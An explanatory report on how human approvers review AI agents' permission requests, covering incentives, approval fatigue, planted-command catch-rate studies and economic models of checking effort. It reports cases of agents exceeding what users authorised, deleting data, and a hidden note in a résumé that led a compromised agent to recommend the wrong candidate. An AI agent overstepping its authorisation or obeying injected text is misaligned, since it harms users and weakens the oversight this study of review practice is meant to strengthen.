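# Incentives on Human Approvers in Commercial AI Agent Deployments

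## What human approvers of AI agents do

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and acts on other software. It may edit files, run commands, send messages or move money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Companies that deploy agents often require them to get a person's consent before taking certain actions. The agent describes the action in an approval request, and that person, the approver, answers yes or no. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "runtime permission requests" for the requests software developers receive when an agent needs permission to execute a command, modify a file or access an outside resource.

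An approver can examine a request or approve it without checking. Which they do depends heavily on their ability, attention and incentives: the rewards for careful review, the consequences of delay, and who is held responsible for a mistake. Both the vendor, which makes the agent, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, shape those incentives.

### One request from start to finish

A worked example in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, shows the mechanics. A user types the instruction "Archive old orders, then delete them." The agent has three tools: one reads data, one writes files, and one runs queries in SQL, the language in which programs address databases. Under the developer's policy, reading goes ahead unasked and the other two tools wait for a person. The agent proposes to write a file named orders_archive.csv and to run this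 query:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2025-01-01'`

The software pauses the agent and saves its state before either step runs, so the wait can last a minute or a weekend. The approver receives two requests, in no fixed order. The deletion request contains only a one-line notice that the tool requires approval, the tool's name, and the query.

A careful approver would want more information. The user said "old", and the agent turned that into a date that nobody has confirmed. The request doesn't include the number of rows to be deleted or whether the query will run on the live database or a copy. The archive file in the other request contains only one order, with columns for its id and total, although the orders table must also have at least a creation date. The sample's delete tool is a dummy that always reports "Deleted 42 rows". LangChain presumably didn't intend any of this as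 a trap, but on that figure, an approver who accepted both requests would have let the agent delete 42 orders while archiving only part of one.

The policy lets the approver approve or reject the deletion. If the approver approves it, the query runs, the model receives the result and the agent moves on. If the approver rejects it, the query does not run, and the model receives an error message with any reason the approver typed. For the file-writing tool, the approver has two more options. One is to edit the call, for instance to correct the archive, and the model then receives a note that a human replaced its version. The other is to respond in the tool's place, which is meant for tools that put a question to a person. LangChain warns against using this option to refuse a call, because the model receives the message as a successful result. If an approver used it to object to the archive,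 the file would not be written, but the agent would continue as if it had been, and the deletion would be its next step.

An approver can approve a request with one click. Rejecting it requires a sentence of explanation and causes some delay, all for nothing if the request was fine. Finding out which answer is right takes more work than either, because the approver has to count the rows, open the archive, and perhaps ask the user what "old" meant. The loss from a wrong approval comes later, if at all, and may fall on someone else.

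Screen layout can widen that gap. Anthropic documents a sample prompt from its coding agent, Claude Code, that shows a command, a short description of it and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The four options are a plain yes, a yes that also stops future prompts for similar commands, a yes that switches to an automatic mode, and a no. If the approver adds a comment to the no, Claude treats it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. A no without a comment, which is the quickest way to refuse, stops the agent's turn in the main conversation.

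### Which actions wait for a person

Vendors and cloud providers give broadly similar advice on where to put these pauses. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need the network, and always before it uses a connected tool labeled "destructive". For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI gives the example of pausing before a tool cancels a customer's order.

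The most detailed scheme of this sort is in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Read-only operations need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter review, possibly by several people. AWS recommends sorting actions by fixed rules, because a language model that has read the same untrusted material as the agent could be deceived by text designed to make a dangerous action look harmless. If no reviewer answers in time, the request should go to someone else or the system should default to a safe choice, typically blocking the action. AWS also warns against requiring approval for every action, because this tires reviewers and leads them to approve requests without properly checking them.

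Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default on several plans. Manual approval returns when the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Under such a system, people are asked to approve fewer requests, and a larger share of those should be worth reading.

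### Four kinds of approver

Researchers often grade a person's involvement by how much the agent may do alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites one such scale, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Such scales leave out what the approver stands to gain or lose, which can differ greatly between people who give the same kind of approval.

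In coding tools, the person who approves the agent's requests is most often the user who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that this user must supervise the agent while trying to get something done with it. Checking takes time from the user's own work. If the orders table belongs to a hobby project, the user bears the whole loss from a bad deletion, but in a company most of the loss falls on other people.

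A colleague who reviews an agent's finished work, typically a programmer reading a proposed change before it joins the shared code, approves only that last step. By then the agent has already run its commands. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any mark in the resulting code. For example, if the agent emptied a database's orders table while testing a clean-up script, the reviewer would see only the script. Reviewers who will have to maintain the code have a reason to care about its quality, but they have much less reason to investigate what the agent did while writing it, and they have their own work to do.

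Other approvers are employees who work through a queue of requests. In the arrangement AWS describes, the agent's workflow stops, a message goes to a separate approval application, and a reviewer there decides. That reviewer did not set the task, gains nothing when it is finished and may not know what the user meant by "old". The clearest signal from the employer may well be a throughput target, meaning a quota, deadline or expected rate for completing requests. If so, spending ten minutes on the deletion makes the target harder to meet, because the queue grows in the meantime.

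The last kind of approver is the second signatory, whose consent a policy requires in addition to someone else's. A sample policy from LangChain requires a database administrator's approval for ordinary SQL queries and a manager's for deleting records, while the agent may read the database's structure without approval. A deployer can require both approvals for deletions. Banks have long had a similar rule, called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, under which one person prepares a transaction and a different person must approve it. The second signatory receives a request that a colleague has already approved, so a refusal implies that the colleague made a mistake. The second signatory's name also stays in the log. Whether this matters depends on blame allocation, the rules and habits that determine who is held responsible for a bad outcome.

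### Scrutiny and rubber-stamping

Scrutiny means examining a request closely enough that the approver would probably refuse a bad one. How much examination that takes depends on the request. A glance is enough for a command that lists files. For a request to delete orders, even a careful reading of the query is not enough, because the fault is in the archive.

Rubber-stamping is approving without scrutiny. It is hard to detect because it leaves the same log entry as a careful approval. Suppose one request in 100 is bad. A perfect approver accepts 99 and a rubber-stamper accepts all 100, so their approval rates, the share of all requests they accept, differ by only one percentage point. Their catch rates, the share of harmful or mistaken requests they refuse, are 100% and 0%, but to compute a catch rate someone has to know which requests were bad.

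Deployers sometimes design human approval as a formality. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes automated systems that include humans "to check a box" and make no real provision for their judgement. Even a conscientious approver may add nothing in such a system.

### Why a bad request gets through

Suppose the approver accepts the deletion and the orders are gone. There are four plausible explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

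The incentive may have been too weak. The approver may have been able to find the problem but not thought it worth the trouble, or may have noticed something odd and let it pass because refusing would have been awkward. Another possibility is approval fatigue, in which a person's attention declines as they answer more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point at which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Salerno and colleagues warn designers of permission systems not to take a run of approvals as a stable preference, since the person may only have been tired.

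The approver may also have lacked information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts approval prompts by how much they reveal. The least informative prompts ask only "Allow this action?", which leaves the user more or less guessing. Many products show the raw command on one line, and a few add an explanation of the risk. Even a full command can hide what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The remaining explanation is that the approver lacked the skill to understand what was on the screen, even though everything necessary was there.

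Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, does not belong to any one of these. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request of the morning. An approver who assumes that the agent is nearly always right sees little point in checking, much as one with a weak incentive would. The same assumption can also affect the judgement of an approver who does check, who may then mistake an archive file with something in it for a complete one. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approvers are exposed to this effect because an approval request always puts the agent's proposal first.

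To tell the causes apart, it helps to ask whether the same person would have caught the problem if promised a large reward for judging this one request correctly. Correct judgment has to include approving a good request, or the approver could collect the reward by refusing everything. The approver must also know that a lottery picked the request, so that the promise isn't a hint.

If an approver who missed a problem would have caught it for a reward, the approver had the ability and did not use it. That points to incentive, though fatigue can give the same result, because a tired person can usually concentrate for one request. Presenting the request at the start of the day, without the reward, separates the two. If the approver then catches the problem, fatigue was the cause. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve vigilance with pay, because a reward that makes a tired approver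 alert for one request will not do so two hundred times in a shift.

If an approver would miss a problem even when rewarded for catching it, testing an expert with the same screen and access can show why. If the expert catches the problem, the approver lacked skill. If the expert also misses it, the information was out of reach. Often the information is available but takes effort to get, which makes a lack of information hard to separate from a lack of incentive. An approver with access to the database can count the rows before answering, and a reward would make that worth doing, but a queue worker who sees only the text of the request cannot count them whatever the reward.

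The test is harder to apply when the job itself has eroded a person's skill. Suppose a queue worker once knew databases well but has spent three years under a quota that left eight seconds for each request. Offered the large reward today, she studies the query carefully and still misses the problem, because she no longer remembers what to look for. By the test, her failure is due to a lack of skill rather than to incentives. That is correct for that day, since no bonus would have saved the orders, but she lost the skill because of the quota. The deployer therefore also has to ask whether she would have caught the problem if her employer had rewarded careful review from her first day. A deployer who asks only about a reward offered today will pay for a training course and keep the quota, which will then erode the new skill.

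Mitchell and colleagues argue for a related mechanism, in which long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight depends on. They connect it to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, which is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. This can happen without quotas, but quotas remove the slow cases that might have kept a reviewer in practice.

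### Who sets the incentives

The vendor designs the approval screen, and so decides how much the approver sees, how many keystrokes a refusal takes, and whether "don't ask again" sits next to "yes". Product metrics, such as tasks finished and time between interruptions, influence these choices. Vendors and buyers use these metrics to judge an agent, and both get worse when an approver stops to think.

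The deployer chooses which actions need approval and who gives it. It can also take some choices away from users. For example, administrators of Claude Code can turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, and individual developers cannot override that setting. Managers set the quota and decide whether time spent checking counts as work and how to treat someone who delayed a job over a request that turned out to be harmless.

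Regulators are less directly involved, but they can make oversight compulsory, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, place human oversight within layers that run from staff and management up to regulators and government. In their account, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it, and a badly designed arrangement gives them the responsibility without the power. Mitchell and colleagues think that developers, deployers and users should work together on oversight. They argue that almost the whole burden now falls on the user.

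## How often approvers catch bad requests

### What an approval rate leaves out

A perfect approver's approval rate is lower than a rubber-stamper's only by the share of requests that are harmful. If 5 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, the perfect approver approves 99.5% and the rubber-stamper 100%.

In practice even that half point gets lost, because approvers also refuse harmless requests. They may misread one, or simply want the agent to do something else. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Then:

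approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

If 5 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by half a percentage point, while refusing 3% of harmless requests instead of none lowers it by about three points. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which means they refuse 30 in every 1,000. Those 30 could include all five harmful requests or none of them. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate at 93%. A fall in the catch rate from 100% to zero would explain only an eighth of the rise from 93% to 97%. The rest would have to come from fewer refusals of harmless requests or from a change in which requests reach users.

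The true share of harmful requests is unknown, and 5 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough guide. The company had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. Irreversible actions include sending an email to a customer, which usually does no harm, so 5 in 1,000 may well be too high an estimate for requests that would cause serious and permanent damage.

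Careful reviewers can also have high approval rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews the first agent's requests to leave its restricted workspace. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of these requests, and OpenAI reports that it still catches many of the actions people would want stopped. Its approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, but this doesn't show that it is less careful.

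Measuring a catch rate directly from ordinary work takes a lot of auditing. If 5 in 1,000 requests are harmful, an auditor would have to judge about 19,000 requests to find the 96 or so harmful ones needed to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. It takes less work to use planted test items, which are deliberately faulty requests inserted to see whether the approver refuses them.

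### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind in August 2026. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

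Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. On the same commands, the automated check that Anthropic was about to put in place of most prompts blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the other two cells:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
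| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the check and the tester allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both software and people to recognise as dangerous.

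Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The check's rate did not change with session length. This looks like approval fatigue, though two other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

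Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so keeping everyone as fresh as they were at the start would have raised the overall catch rate by only a few percentage points.

It is harder to judge how well the 13.6% applies to real work. With 1,053 testers, chance alone could shift it by only about two points either way. But the testers were not working on their own code, a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and Anthropic mentions no bonus for a right answer. A developer whose own database was at risk would have more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work often looks routine. Developers at work might therefore catch more or fewer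 harmful requests than the testers did, and the study has no comparison group that would show which.

The testers' skill is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption on its chart, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison accepts that asking people to approve actions every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check still misses 11% of the commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

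Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and its August announcement doesn't give the share of harmless requests that the testers or the check refused. A catch rate means little without that share, because a check that blocks everything catches 100% of bad requests. An earlier evaluation by Anthropic partly fills this gap. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's own staff, so it was not catching dangerous commands by refusing at random.

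The same evaluation included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. Such a person may be far above the 13.6% average for all testers.

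### Refusals and harm in real sessions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work, but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites the contrast as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but users also have reason to reject many more plans, since a plan can be harmless and still not be what they wanted. Rejecting a poor plan also gets the user a better one a minute later, while refusing a dangerous command brings no visible benefit because the damage never happens.

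Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10. Among flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under the automated check. The share was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

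The difference may come from the kinds of jobs users approved manually rather than from the approvers. The check was optional at that time, and Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for live databases and used the check for safer jobs. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if both methods caught the same share of bad requests.

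Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged under each method. Suppose each method was used in the same number of sessions, and ten sessions under each were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 159 sessions under manual approval and 417 under the check, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two methods were equally safe. Nobody can rule this out without knowing the number of unflagged sessions.

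The harm figures may also understate the check's misses, because the grader and the check are both models and may mistake the same harmful actions for harmless ones. And a harmful action in a manual session did not necessarily reach a person, since many users have created rules that exempt whole classes of commands from approval. The harm figures fit the view that manual approval catches little, but the planted commands are much better evidence for it.

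Deployers have published less. At Gusto, a payroll software company that Anthropic presents as a customer, the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is effective. But without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful, a reader learns no more from a block rate than from an approval rate.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

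Instead of approving each action, a user can let an agent run, watch it, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

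Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that some may only have been adjusting the settings to their preferences, since the product started everyone on manual approval. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, so they may not include people who quit because it destroyed their files in the first week.

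The reasons for interrupting give little sign that users were guarding against harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the list has no separate category for preventing dangerous actions. Interrupting also comes too late for fast actions, such as a deletion that takes a second.

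The increase is also small in absolute terms, since experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without intervening. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same data and says these users "don't intervene much more often".

Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step is harder on a long task, but a long task also has more steps at which something can go wrong.

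### Catch rates in other experiments

Academic and independent experiments have produced much higher catch rates than Anthropic's, under conditions that made bad requests easier to catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv and asked to send it. The recipient was approved and the file name was ordinary, so anyone who saw only the last step could not have seen the violation.

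Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
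| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Better information clearly helped approvers catch harmful requests. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Hossain and colleagues could not establish that rearranging those facts helped further, because their estimate of that effect was compatible with zero. Even with the best screen, people let through about a quarter of the harmful requests, and the typical decision took twice as long as with the simplest screen.

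These rates would be hard to sustain where harmful requests are rare. If 5 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, volunteers using the best screen would catch about 4 of them and refuse about 141 harmless requests. With the simplest screen, they would catch about 2 and refuse about 83 harmless requests. Either way, they would refuse roughly 37 harmless requests for each harmful one they caught. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all prompts, far fewer than the volunteers would at these rates. The two groups saw different kinds of requests, but sensible people would still behave somewhat differently in the two settings, because refusing a doubtful request is probably worthwhile when half of all requests are harmful and usually just wastes time when almost none are.

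Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered experiment with people who did not work in software. In one group, 34 participants decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. They refused about 60% of those 7 actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task needed, spending about eight seconds on each prompt.

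The refusal rate depends noticeably on what counts as a bad request. Only 7 of the 34 allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for that call, but many people would welcome it. Excluding the call raises the group's refusal rate for actions beyond the task to 68%.

A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer that let 8 needed actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. Participants refused those seven 54% of the time, no better than the people who had answered every prompt, even though they saw fewer prompts and most of them deserved a refusal. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time. When actions beyond the task came up for approval, they allowed 67% of them. The 67% is not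 strictly comparable with the other groups' results, because each person's rules determined which actions came up.

Yan's result matters for any deployer that plans to have software flag suspicious requests and a person decide on them. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. If the check had sent those commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had given the same answers, the catch rate would have fallen from 89% to 13%. A conspicuous warning might have changed some answers. Yan's prompts had no such warning, so the experiment can show only that sending people fewer and worse requests does not by itself make them stricter.

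One of the lowest detection rates comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 participants did realistic jobs with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a note hidden in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise the risks of AI. Nobody asked them to approve a particular action, so the 8.6% shows how rarely people notice a problem while focused on a job and is not strictly a catch rate.

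The other results may also differ so much mainly because participants in Hossain's and Yan's experiments only had to judge requests, for ten to twenty minutes, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task when the prompt appeared. Most people who use a coding agent are in the same position as those testers, so 13.6% is probably the better guide for them. The range of 45% to 76% may be closer to what a reviewer with a queue of requests can catch at the beginning of a shift, when bad requests are common.

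Observing how hard approvers work cannot replace testing them with planted items. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained defects that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A manager who counted tests or asked participants how sure they were would have learned little about which defects they had missed.

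### Requests that nobody examines

These experiments all measure what happens when a person is asked to approve an action, but in real deployments the person often isn't asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the user approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works, but they suggest that more damage comes from a lack of review than from careless review.

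The same is true of finished code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* covers 268 agent-written changes that projects of some size accepted in July and August 2026. Of these, 54.5% had no human reviewer other than the author. Among the better-known agents, the share with a reviewer ranged from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for Codex and Devin, though these samples are small. The person who ran the agent may have read the code before accepting it, but even colleagues who caught every fault they saw would miss any in the more than half of changes they didn't review.

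Surveys can at least show how often developers say they skip close review. Of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. This is sometimes reasonable, because many such actions are harmless. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or medical harm, reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types.

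Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit what their agents do, so the others would have trouble working out afterwards which bad requests they had approved.

Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who had heard of at least one problem, 70% often did so, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. In the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners'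 scrutiny depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how severe the consequences could be and how much time they had.

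## Why careful review is hard to reward

Trust, stakes and time influence how closely developers look, and they are also the main terms of a simple economic model of review. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who receives an answer from an AI system and either accepts it or works the problem out alone. The model explains why a sensible person might approve requests without reading them.

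### When approving unread pays

Let *a* be the chance that the AI's answer is right, and *r* the chance that the person would be right after working it out. Being right brings the person a gain *g*, being wrong brings a loss *l*, and working it out costs effort worth *k* either way. The expected payoffs are:

accepting: *ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*

working it out: *rg* − (1 − *r*)*l* − *k*

Accepting is at least as good whenever

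*a* ≥ *r* − *k* / (*g* + *l*)

The stakes, *g* + *l*, are how much better off the person is being right than wrong. So the person accepts when the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus the effort divided by the stakes.

Suppose 99.5% of an agent's requests are fine, so an approver who approves them all unread is right 99.5% of the time. Reading a request properly takes $2 worth of the approver's time and raises that figure to 99.9%. If a queue worker stands to lose $100 from a wrong decision, reading saves the worker an average of $0.40 per request, so the worker does better to approve unread. Reading becomes worthwhile only when the worker stands to lose more than $500. The company that owns the orders table might lose $50,000 if the table is lost, so the same reading is worth $200 to the company.

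The worker in this example is unbiased and knows exactly how reliable the agent is. Holstein and colleagues point out that the incentive to accept disappears only when effort is no burden to the worker.

Approvers seldom redo an agent's work from scratch. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, come closer to the job with a model of a worker who hands a task to an AI system and then decides how hard to check the result. The worker's net gain from checking is:

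error rate × chance of detecting an error × (stakes × chance of then getting it right − cost of redoing the work) − cost of checking

An approver who finds a fault in the deletion request has to write a reason, wait, and read the agent's next attempt. If that trouble outweighs the approver's personal stake, the approver is better off not finding the fault. The formula also multiplies all the benefits of checking by the error rate, so they shrink as the AI makes fewer mistakes, while the burden of checking stays the same. With the example cost functions Huang and colleagues use, a worker's best level of effort reaches zero while the AI still makes some mistakes.

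In this model, a slight change in a worker's ability or the AI's can also make the worker switch abruptly from doing a task by hand to delegating it unchecked. A better AI can therefore leave the employer worse off if workers who are poor at checking start delegating to it before its work is as good as their own. Huang and colleagues illustrate their terms with one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time by about a third. A difference of two cases could be chance, so the example only illustrates the trade-off.

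There is some direct evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of practice, describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more noticeable. It cautions that nearly all such evidence predates agents that work alone for long stretches.

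### Paying for right decisions

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that motivating approvers by paying them for being right becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a rational firm might respond by delaying a better AI system, dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

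Paying approvers for each right decision is an expensive way to encourage careful review when bad requests are rare. Suppose reviewing a request costs the approver $2 and catches 80% of bad requests, and one request in 1,000 is bad. An approver who always clicks yes is right 99.9% of the time. Reviewing raises that to 99.98%, an improvement of 0.0008, so the reward for each right decision must be at least $2 / 0.0008, or $2,500, to make reviewing worthwhile. If one request in 100 is bad, $250 is enough. The employer pays this reward on nearly every request, because nearly every decision is right. If one request in 1,000 is bad, the employer would pay about $2.5 million per 1,000 requests to stop an average of 0.8 bad requests.

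Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, the worker chooses how much effort to spend on catching its errors, and the employer sees only whether the final output is correct. Their first theorem assumes that the worker is risk-neutral and that pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs. Under these assumptions, expected pay per task must be at least *C*/*p* to sustain a given level of effort, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level. As in the example, this is because effort changes the outcome only in the fraction *p* of cases where the AI is wrong.

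Spot checks do not solve this problem. An employer who checks a random tenth of decisions and pays only for those must offer ten times as much for each. Agreement checks, which reward workers for giving the same answer as others, fail for the same reason.

The second theorem extends the result to any scheme in which pay depends only on which outputs were right and never falls when more are right, including bonuses for reaching a target. The lower bound is much weaker for these schemes. For a worker indifferent to risk, it grows as log(1/*p*), so it only doubles when the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. It still grows without limit, and Yin and colleagues conclude that no schedule of rewards based on accuracy can avoid the problem.

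That conclusion is too strong for an employer who knows the error rate. The proof assumes that a single payment rule must sustain effort at every possible error rate, but an employer could change the rule as the agent improves. Suppose the employer pays a bonus only if every decision in a batch of 1,000 requests was right. With one bad request in 1,000, an approver has an 82% chance of earning the bonus by checking everything and a 37% chance by checking nothing. A bonus of about $4,430 makes the higher chance worth the $2,000 of effort, and the approver can't do better by checking only some of the requests. The expected cost is about $3.63 per request instead of $2,500.

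But the batch bonus has serious practical problems. Someone has to determine whether all 1,000 decisions were right. A careful approver still loses the bonus 18% of the time, and an approver who learns of a mistake halfway through has no reason to check the rest. The batch also has to grow as the agent improves. If one request in 100,000 is bad, the batch needs 100,000 requests.

### What the theorems assume

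Both theorems assume that the employer cannot fine the approver. An employer who could charge $2,500 for each wrong approval would give the approver the same reason to look as the $2,500 reward did. Pay of $2.50 per request would then cover both the effort and the 50 cents a careful approver could expect to lose in fines. Few people would take a job where an honest mistake cost them $2,500, but blame and the threat of dismissal can act as informal fines.

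The model also assumes that a worker who checks never turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is a serious omission for approvers, because checking improves their accuracy only if they catch more bad requests than they refuse harmless ones. With one bad request in 1,000 and a catch rate of 80%, the gain disappears once the approver refuses about one harmless request in 1,250. Above that rate, a bonus for accuracy rewards approving everything without checking. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused at least 8% of harmless requests, a hundred times that rate. A deployer can correct for this by making an approved bad request count for more than a refused harmless one.

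The approver must also know the error rate. An approver who thinks one request in 10,000 is bad, when the true figure is one in 1,000, needs a reward ten times as large. Huang and colleagues find the same tendency in an extension of their model, where workers who overestimate the AI delegate more and their employer gets worse results.

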